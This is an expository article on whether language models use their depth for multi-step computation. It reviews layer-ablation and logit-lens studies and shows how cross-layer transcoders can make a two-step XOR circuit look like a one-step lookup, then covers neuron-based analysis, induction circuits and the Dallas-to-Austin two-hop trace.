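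The main results come from only ten problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For each pair of layers, the researchers took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need its later layers only rarely. A low maximum is stronger evidence of independence than a low average, but a single unusual token can make the maximum high. The sample is also small enough to miss rare computations. If one problem in a hundred requires a particular computation, a random sample of ten will miss it 90% of the time.

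The test also doesn't control for how much each layer adds to the residual stream. Skipping an early layer removes a larger share of the stream than skipping a late one, so it may disturb later layers more even if they respond equally to early and late changes of the same size.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, included a control of this kind in a different test. If $g_l(h)$ is what layer $l$ adds when it receives the stream $h$, the interaction term for neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$ is

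$$g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

Kim and Lim measured the part of layer $j$'s write that depends on layer $i$ and divided its length by the length of layer $j$'s whole write. During training, the typical ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.54 in Pythia-6.9B and from 0.39 to 0.80 in OLMo-1B. They also measured interactions that require three to six neighbouring layers to be present together. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, subtracting the interaction from the residual stream harmed predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

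Neighbouring layers in these models therefore depend strongly on each other. This is compatible with the Llama results, because the figures average over the whole network, and in Pythia-410m the interactions became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. A layer that cancels part of the previous layer's output, as Patrawala and colleagues observed, also produces an interaction, so dependence does not always mean that one layer builds on another's result.

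### Why late layers can still matter

A layer can be important to a prediction even if no other layer uses its output. Suppose the first half of a network writes features for France, and each of twenty late layers reads them and raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.2 relative to its only competitor. Together, the late layers raise the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 98%, but removing any one of them doesn't change what the other nineteen write.

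These twenty layers form shallow circuits working in parallel. If they make similar estimates with different errors, they also form an ensemble that could explain inverse-depth scaling. But the first half may have needed several steps to produce the France features, so the whole computation may not be shallow even though the late layers work independently.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth where layers stop affecting later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. They consider this wasteful, because many tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens.

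The extra layers still seem to help. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models performed better even after the researchers accounted for width. This is only a correlation, and deeper models may differ in other ways, such as their training data.

### Which layers read one another directly

When a researcher skips layer 10 and layer 50 changes, layer 50 may have read layer 10's output directly, or it may have responded to changes in the layers between them. To isolate the direct connection, Csordás and colleagues removed layer $s$'s write from the input of layer $l$ alone:

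$$\bar{h}_l = h_l - (h_{s+1} - h_s)$$

They then measured how much layer $l$'s output changed, and repeated this for every pair of layers to map which layers build directly on which. Strong connections were sparse, and the connected layers could be far apart. An early layer writing information that a much later layer reads would produce this pattern. When the researchers restricted the map to effects on later tokens, it highlighted mechanisms that work across several layers and tokens, such as induction heads.

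Up to about layer 40 of 64, the layers of Qwen 3 32B hardly build on what earlier layers computed at previous tokens. A single layer then reads the output of many earlier layers and carries most of that information to later tokens.

Long-range connections are also visible in the weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored the virtual weights between each component and every later one. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes and $R$ is the matrix through which another reads, the score is

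$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models, attention heads had strong connections spanning many layers. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not searched for them. Weights show only which components could communicate, whereas the Llama and Qwen maps measure what happens on real text.

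Neither kind of map shows how many gates a connection involves, and a strong connection through a head with a fixed attention pattern may involve none. Even if layer 30 uses layer 10's output and layer 50 uses layer 30's, the two connections may carry unrelated information.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

In a multi-step computation, each step needs the result of the one before, so later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a method they call residual erasure. They replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average stream that carried no specific information, then measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed. If a model solves (3 + 4) × 2 in two steps, it might still need the information at "2" in layers where it no longer needs the information at "3" and "4".

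In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the network again contributed little. Qwen 3 models used information from the tokens until later in the network, but they did not use information for later steps at greater depth than information for earlier steps. A second method, which traces gradients from the answer back to each token and layer, gave similar results.

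This is weaker evidence against composition than it may appear. Attention could copy all three numbers to the last position by the middle of the network, and later layers could then calculate the answer there in steps. Erasing the original tokens at that stage would make no difference, because the last position would already hold copies of them.

For a more systematic test, the researchers summarised the influence of all layers in a depth score. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future tokens, or on their predictions, the score is the average layer number weighted by effect:

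$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They computed the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of maths problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE. It did not rise with difficulty or number of hops in any of the Llama and Qwen models they tested this way.

A small amount of extra computation would barely change this score. Suppose the first 40 layers of a model have equal effects and the rest have none. The score is then 20.5. If a harder question increases the effects of layers 31 to 35 by a fifth, the score rises only to 20.8. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it can miss a chain of steps that starts and finishes at one token. And a model can solve a harder MATH problem by writing a longer solution, without using more layers for any single token.

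Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model stops building its prediction and starts refining it, and they located this layer in three ways. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

| How they located the transition | Everyday language (HellaSwag) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Contest maths (AIME24) |
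|---|---|---|---|
| Writes begin to strengthen the stream | Layer 43 | Layer 46 | Layer 46 |
| Logit lens is halfway to the final prediction | Layer 60 | Layer 57 | Layer 59 |
| Logit lens shares over 30% of its top five tokens with the final prediction | Layer 61 | Layer 59 | Layer 60 |

None of the three measures shows models consistently using more depth on harder problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more depth either, so Hu and colleagues attribute those models' better reasoning to the longer text. But the location of the transition depends on how it is defined, ranging from two-thirds of the way through the network to near its end. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can also be erratic. For one small model, the second method put the transition at layer 20 on everyday language, layer 1 on grade-school maths and layer 24 on contest maths.

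### A more controlled test of difficulty

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. For their own test, they used short stories about family relationships, ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The model had to combine between two and ten relationships and answer in a single token, so it could not write out intermediate steps.

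In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and patched the original activation back in at different layers. In longer stories, information about the changed word began to move to other tokens at earlier layers, which suggests the models spread its processing over more of the network.

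A model can reach the right answer at a later layer without using a longer chain of steps. Suppose a wrong answer starts 3 logits ahead, and each layer raises the right answer's logit without using another layer's result. If each layer adds 1, the right answer takes the lead after four layers. If a harder story provides weaker evidence and each layer adds only 0.5, it takes the lead after seven.

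Training on the task had a larger effect. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models used much more of their depth to combine information and reached answers to harder stories in later layers. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Training only the attention weights preserved both abilities. It also led models to use more layers to combine information in longer stories, but the answers did not become readable any later.

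Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, although they judged this by inspecting four examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same data made little difference.

The training method can also change how a model uses its depth without specialising it in one task. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, started with shallow models and repeatedly inserted copies of their middle layers during training. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had higher depth scores than a conventionally trained one. They also solved 16 to 19% of a set of maths word problems, compared with 14% for the conventional model, despite having almost the same average loss. But a higher depth score is not a reliable sign of better reasoning, because a model trained with another method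 had a lower depth score than the conventional one and still did better on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks.

### The same computation over more layers

If deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation, a shallower model should contain little information about the results. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two independently trained models, Qwen2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the large model's stream at layer $l$ from the small model's stream at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

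$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5\text{B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14\text{B}} \rVert}$$

The best of these 1,344 maps connected layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one halfway through the large model. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more layers.

This computation could still have several steps, with the larger model using more layers for each step. The maps could also miss new steps that contribute little to the stream's squared length. If the relative error is already 0.30, failing to predict an additional feature that accounts for 0.1% of the squared length raises the error only to 0.302. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison covers only one pair of models.

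### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that early layers guess common tokens, and that later layers replace these guesses as information about the context builds up. They read predictions from intermediate layers with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned linear adjustment at each layer.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the output. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20 of 32. When a factual answer had three tokens, the first became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer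 12. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions.

This is consistent with the flat depth scores, because the tuned lens shows when a token becomes readable, while the depth score shows which layers influence later tokens. A token could become readable late because its computation has many steps, or because separate contributions take many layers to add up.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top ranks by about the middle of the network, and the model chose among them later. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied an activation from a question about sentiment into a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a later one. The model had therefore represented the type of answer by that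 later layer. But the final choice need not depend on an earlier step that collected the options. As in additive factual recall, some components could raise the scores of all four letters while others separately raised the score of the right one.

The early guesses may also be partly an effect of the lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. When a layer contains little useful information about the next token, the closest match is to predict each token according to how often it occurs, so common words rank highest. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which the most common token had a thousand times less influence on training, and that token still dominated the early layers. They take this as evidence that the result reflects the limited information in those layers. But the layers could lack information without the model writing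 a guess into the stream for later layers to correct. To test whether it writes one, researchers would have to remove the supposed guess and check whether later layers write something different.

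## When the analysis tool makes a circuit look shallow

Researchers often count a circuit's steps on a simplified copy of the model because the copy is easier to read. The count can be wrong even when the copy gives the right answers. Many such copies use a cross-layer transcoder, which Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the Dallas question and the bomb request in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Experiments on a small network with hand-set weights show that this tool can represent a two-step circuit as a one-step circuit, and that its training objective favours doing so.

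### From transcoder to attribution graph

Let $x_l$ be what the MLP in layer $l$ reads from the residual stream, and $m_l$ what it writes. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder belongs to one layer $s$, where it reads a direction $r_i$, its encoder vector. Its strength is

$$z_i = \text{JumpReLU}(r_i \cdot x_s)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature of an ordinary transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector $d_i^{(l)}$ for its own layer and for every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $l$ is therefore a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

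$$\hat{m}_l = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i \le l} z_i\, d_i^{(l)}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{m}_l$ and $m_l$, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

*Circuit Tracing* turns the trained transcoder into an attribution graph, a map of the steps behind one prediction:

1. Replace each MLP's output with its reconstruction.
2. Add back whatever error the reconstruction makes on this prompt, so that every activation matches the original model.
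3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which leaves the features' thresholds as the only nonlinear steps.
4. Compute an edge from each active feature to each later feature that reads what it wrote.
5. Remove the features and edges that have little influence on the output.

The edge from a source feature $s$ in layer $l_s$ to a target feature $t$ in layer $l_t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l = l_s}^{l_t - 1} r_t \cdot \big(K_l\, d_s^{(l)}\big)$$

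Here $K_l$ is the matrix that the skip connections and frozen heads apply to a vector on its way from layer $l$ to the target. If no head is involved and we ignore the frozen scaling, $K_l$ leaves the vector unchanged. Suppose a feature in layer 5 has strength 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 5, 6 and 7 have dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the encoder vector of a feature in layer 8. The edge is then $2 \times (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2$. Each feature along a path counts as one gate.

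The corrections in step 2 guarantee that the copy matches the model on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph contains the right steps. Without the corrections, Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the model on about half of the test prompts.

Step 3 can hide computation too, as it did with the disguised bomb request. In another case, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to features that respond to tokens following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

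### Why features write to several layers

The tool's designers let features write to many layers because neighbouring layers may work together like one large MLP to compute a single feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that transcoders confined to one layer each would tend to learn such a feature again at each layer, filling the graph with duplicates.

In *Circuit Tracing*, the per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1. When transcoders of each kind had 10 million features, the average path from prompt to output had a length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a feature the transcoder missed.

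But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that if the model really works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer transcoder is "mechanistically unfaithful", meaning it reaches the same result as the model by a different mechanism.

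### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Nobody knows the true circuit in the Copenhagen case, so we can't use it to tell which graph is right. In a one-week research sprint, interpretability researchers avoided this problem by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is either 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons, and layer 1 has a single neuron that takes input from all four. The neurons use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

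| Neuron | True case: a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | False case: a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e = ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| f = ReLU(b − a − 1) | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so 0 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so 0 |
| g = ReLU(c − d − 1) | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so 0 |
| h = ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so 0 |
| i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

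Exactly one of e and f is 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when a and b are equal. The same holds for g and h. The sum of e, f, g and h reaches 2 only when both XORs are true, so i is 1 in four of the 16 possible cases. This is a multi-step circuit, because the gate in layer 1 reads the outputs of the gates in layer 0.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of these features each activated on one of the four true cases and wrote the final answer directly into the output of layer 1. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

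An idealised version of one of the first four features is ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3). In the true case above, it gives 4 − 3 = 1. In the false case, the input to the ReLU is 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is 0. Four such features, one for each true case, compute i correctly on all 16 inputs in a single step.

The resulting graph shows the inputs producing the intermediate values and, separately, the answer. The link from the intermediate values to the answer is missing. The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept this link. Their features in layer 1 read only the directions that held e, f, g and h.

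The two graphs make different predictions about interventions. If we remove e from the stream in the true case before layer 1 reads it, the real network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes from true to false. According to the cross-layer graph, the answer should stay the same.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty makes the shortcut cheap. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for each feature depends on its strength multiplied by the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

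$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

Writing the same vectors with $N$ separate features, one per layer, gives a total length of $N$. For nine layers, the single feature has length 3 and the separate features have a total length of 9. In the small network, the penalty is about 1.4 for a single feature that writes to both layers and 2 for one feature in each layer. The actual penalty also passes through a function that levels off (tanh), so additional writing adds even less to the penalty once a feature is strongly active. Some transcoders use no penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active features, so a feature that is already active can write to more layers without adding to the count.

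One objection is that shallow descriptions tend to need many more features. The XOR example can test this if it is extended to an AND of $n$ XORs. A two-step network needs $2n + 1$ gates, while a lookup table like the one the transcoder learned needs $2^n$ features, one for each input that makes the AND true. With two XORs, the lookup table is smaller, at four features against five gates. With ten XORs, it needs 1,024 features against 21 gates, and with twenty, about a million against 41.

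However, the penalty applies to the features active on a given input, and only one of the true-case features is active at a time. The size of the dictionary limits the shortcut instead. A transcoder with millions of features has room for many small lookup tables but not for every combination that occurs in language. The team acknowledges that such shortcuts may be infeasible in models with far more possible inputs.

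Some computations are also hard to reduce to a single feature. Suppose a feature should respond only to additions whose sum is 5. Its input before the threshold is a linear sum, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on the first two, it must be active on at least one of the others. Consistent with this, *Circuit Tracing* found features for particular pairs of digits that feed into features for the sum. Cross-layer transcoders can therefore show intermediate steps, as in the Dallas graph. Because the training objective favours fewer steps, the presence of a step in such a graph is better evidence than its absence.

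### Evidence from GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

If the shortcut is common in language models, cross-layer transcoders should use many features in early layers and few in later ones. The team trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer version, trained with the same combined loss, had similar numbers of active features across layers.

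The pattern is less extreme in a newer model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base that could divide 360 active features per token freely among 36 layers. It used the most in the middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3, one of the easiest, still received 13.8, while the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the first layers' large share to how easily features there can write to later layers. A transcoder trained with a sparsity penalty also peaked in layer 16, so transcoders don't always use layer 0 heavily.

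In Gemma-2-2B, the team traced what contributed to the top token on several dozen prompts. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up fairly evenly through the network. The transcoders were trained by other groups, so they may differ in more than the cross-layer design.

Either a skipped step or a merged repetition could produce these patterns. When the cross-layer transcoder turned seven Copenhagen features into features in layer 1, it also moved credit to the start of the network, as its designers intended. Evidence for a skipped step has to include an intermediate feature that does something different from the features before and after it.

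The team's best candidate comes from the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of features together produced this answer. One promoted all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs by promoting other present-tense verbs. On this reading, the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a correction from memory.

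The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. On this reading, the model looks up the next word of a memorised text.

To test the verb-list features, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering against the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in a licence the researchers made up, it likewise produced forms such as "publishing".

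This shows that the verb-list features are not specific to the memorised licence and can affect the answer. But they missed nearly half of the verb lists, so the label may be too broad. The steering result also doesn't show how much the model normally relies on these features for this text. The team accepts that the shallow reading may be correct here, and the intermediate structure an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

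### Testing the link between layers

A proposed ablation test separates a shared feature from a real intermediate step. The researcher leaves the earlier layer's output in the residual stream but hides it from the later layer. Removing a neuron entirely would not distinguish the two cases, because neurons matter in both. If the later layer can still do its part, the two layers work in parallel. If the behaviour disappears, the later layer needed the earlier layer's result.

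Amplification falls between these outcomes. Suppose two layers each add 1 to a feature, for a total of 2. Hiding the first layer's output from the second leaves the total at 2 if both layers read the original input, but reduces it to 1 if the second layer adds 1 only because it reads the first layer's output. A partial loss could therefore mean that one layer is strengthening what another has already written. In the XOR network, by contrast, hiding e, f, g and h from layer 1 reduces i from 1 to 0.

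The directions of the two outputs help distinguish these cases. A later layer that writes in nearly the same direction as the earlier one is probably strengthening the same feature, while one that writes in a nearly perpendicular direction has probably computed something new. The test is easy in the XOR network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, the researcher first has to find the intermediate direction, and can't get it from a cross-layer transcoder that has skipped it.

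The main interventions in *Circuit Tracing* are less suited to finding skipped steps. They change what a feature writes over a range of layers, and the MLPs within that range cannot respond to the change. In the XOR network, editing a lookup feature across both layers would change the answer exactly as the incorrect graph predicts, because the intervention overwrites the layer-1 neuron's output.

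*Circuit Tracing* also compared the effects of perturbations in the frozen copy and in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more in later layers. The graphs are therefore less reliable for long-range connections than for short ones, and claims about shallow circuits usually depend on the long-range connections.

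### Inputs outside the training set

A commenter on the team's write-up suggested giving the XOR network inputs other than 1 and −1. An unfaithful copy should then give different answers from the original, whereas a per-layer copy might still agree with it. For example, when a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are 1, all four features of the idealised lookup table are 0. In the network, e is 2, the other three intermediate values are 0, and i is 1. Nobody has reported running this test on the transcoder the team trained.

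The team welcomed the idea and suggested it might also help explain why their cross-layer transcoders did poorly on memorised text. But they did not accept that agreement on new inputs would be enough. Two models could multiply correctly on every input, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a circuit diagram of one would still be wrong for the other. The commenter replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

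The difference matters more if a researcher wants to change the model rather than just predict its answers. Ablation and steering can put the network into internal states that no ordinary input produces, so two circuits that agree on every input can still respond differently to an intervention such as removing e from the stream.

The team's preferred way to make the tool more faithful is to penalise each decoder vector separately, which would raise the penalty for writing to $N$ layers from $\sqrt{N}$ to $N$. Another commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another idea is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts.

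*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a third idea, training a transcoder to match the model's derivatives as well as its outputs. This should expose the error in the XOR network. In the true case, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount, but a copy with no active features in layer 1 would not respond.

### Circuits from other methods

Other kinds of circuit besides attribution graphs also depend on the method. Li and Subramani also measured consistency, the extent to which different examples of a task use the same parts. In their circuits of heads and whole MLPs, 78 to 89% of the components in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, depending on the extraction method. For circuits of single neurons, the figure was about 4%. The circuits of whole components were therefore consistent but barely specific to a task, while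 the neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so using learned features did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

The two extraction methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits scored 0.23 for overlap, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. A published circuit that passes an ablation test may still be only one of several descriptions, which may differ in their number of steps.

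### Reading the neurons directly

Neurons are the model's own gates, and each writes to only one layer, so a graph made of neurons can't show layer 20's computation as happening in layer 1. In the XOR network, the five neurons are the circuit. Researchers turned to transcoders mainly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several 2026 studies have challenged this view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really just neurons. It also reports that replacing MLPs with transcoders changed the model's output probabilities more than replacing them with any of the neuron-based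 versions.

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that networks are largely readable without a trained substitute. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what qualifies as one job.

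A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the outputs of different layers easier to compare.

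The earlier *Circuit Tracing* found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on every measure of interpretability and graph quality. But for these comparisons it set all weakly active neurons to zero, and it judged what a neuron means largely from the text that activates it. The newer studies use different tests, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones.

Neuron graphs can also become very large. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active experts of each layer of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within that amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the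 share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

Analyzing neurons directly avoids the shortcut in the XOR example, but it brings back the repetition that cross-layer transcoders were designed to remove. If seven layers in turn strengthen a Copenhagen feature without computing anything new, a neuron graph may show a path of seven gates and make a shallow circuit look deep.

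## Circuits with real intermediate steps

The clearest examples of multi-step circuits come from small trained models, where researchers can test almost every connection. They have also found examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-size language model, but have checked those far less completely.

### Induction

Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An earlier head has marked "Sally" to show that "Aunt" came just before it. At the second "Aunt", an induction head finds this mark and raises the logit of "Sally".

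In this source-to-target circuit, the mark is the source feature, the later head's attention pattern is the gate, and the raised logit is the target. If the early head always attends to the preceding token, its pattern depends only on position and adds no gate, so induction takes two attention layers but only one gate. Unlike the gates in Mack's equation, this gate compares two inputs, the mark and the current token, and neither is useful without the other.

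Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trace induction inside a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences of ten possible states. A Markov chain generates each sequence, which means that a fixed table gives the probability of each next state after each current one. In a simplified version of the network without MLPs, the finished circuit predicts

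$$\hat{\pi} = \sum_i A_i x_i, \qquad A_i \propto e^{\beta m_i}$$

Here $x_i$ indicates which state is at position $i$, $m_i$ measures how strongly the early head has marked that position with the current state, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the later head responds to marks.

In the sequence A B A C A B A, the current state is A, and the states that followed earlier As are B, C and B. With clear marks and a large $\beta$, the network predicts B with a probability of two-thirds and C with one-third. If $\beta$ is zero, the later head attends evenly to all seven positions, and the network predicts the overall frequencies of 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. A large $\beta$ doesn't help much if the early head spreads its attention evenly, because the marks are then similar nearly everywhere. Almost all of the benefit comes from the interaction between the two heads, so the training loss plateaus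 and then drops suddenly once both have begun to form.

Before training converges, the simplified network's output is a weighted sum over four paths, which pass through neither head, either one, or both. Afterward, all the weight is on the path through the later head alone. The early head contributes only by determining $A_i$, so an analysis that freezes attention would show a circuit of one head. The graphs from *Circuit Tracing* have this problem. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph links "Sally" features directly to the output without showing why the model attended to "Sally".

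### Gates on both sides of a sum

Induction appeared when Gibson and colleagues trained the full network on more than about 94 different chains. With fewer, the network memorised the chains and used the sequence to recognise which one it was seeing. To trace the circuit, they replaced what one block passes to another with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. In slightly different notation, they describe the result as

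$$c = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad p = \psi(s_n, c)$$

The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second layer's attention averages these vectors into $c$, which identifies the chain. The last MLP, $\psi$, combines $c$ with the current state $s_n$ to give $p$, the predicted probabilities for the next state.

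This circuit needs a gate before the average. For example, the sequences ABABAB… and AABBAABB… are both half As and half Bs, but the first never repeats a state and the second does so half the time. If $\lambda$ were linear, it would be one vector for the earlier state plus another for the later state. Its average would then depend only on how often each state occurs, so it would be the same for both sequences. A gate that opens only for the pair AA gives an average of 0 for the first sequence and about a quarter for the second.

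A gate is also needed after the average. If the chain and the current state each added their own amount to the logits, switching chains would shift the logits in the same way whatever the current state was, but for most pairs of probability tables the required shift depends on the current state.

Patching confirmed that the average is a real intermediate value. When the researchers copied it from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. Between the two gates, however, the evidence about the chain combines by addition, so a circuit can have an additive stage and still require several steps.

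Which circuit formed depended on learning speed as well as the number of chains. Slowing only the early head's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed for induction, with the architecture unchanged. The researchers describe this as a race between circuits, in which an early lead can decide the outcome.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the two-hop question "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both promote "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating other features that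 promote "Austin" specifically.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capitals group, and the model's top answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). Suppressing the capitals group instead made "Texas" the top answer.

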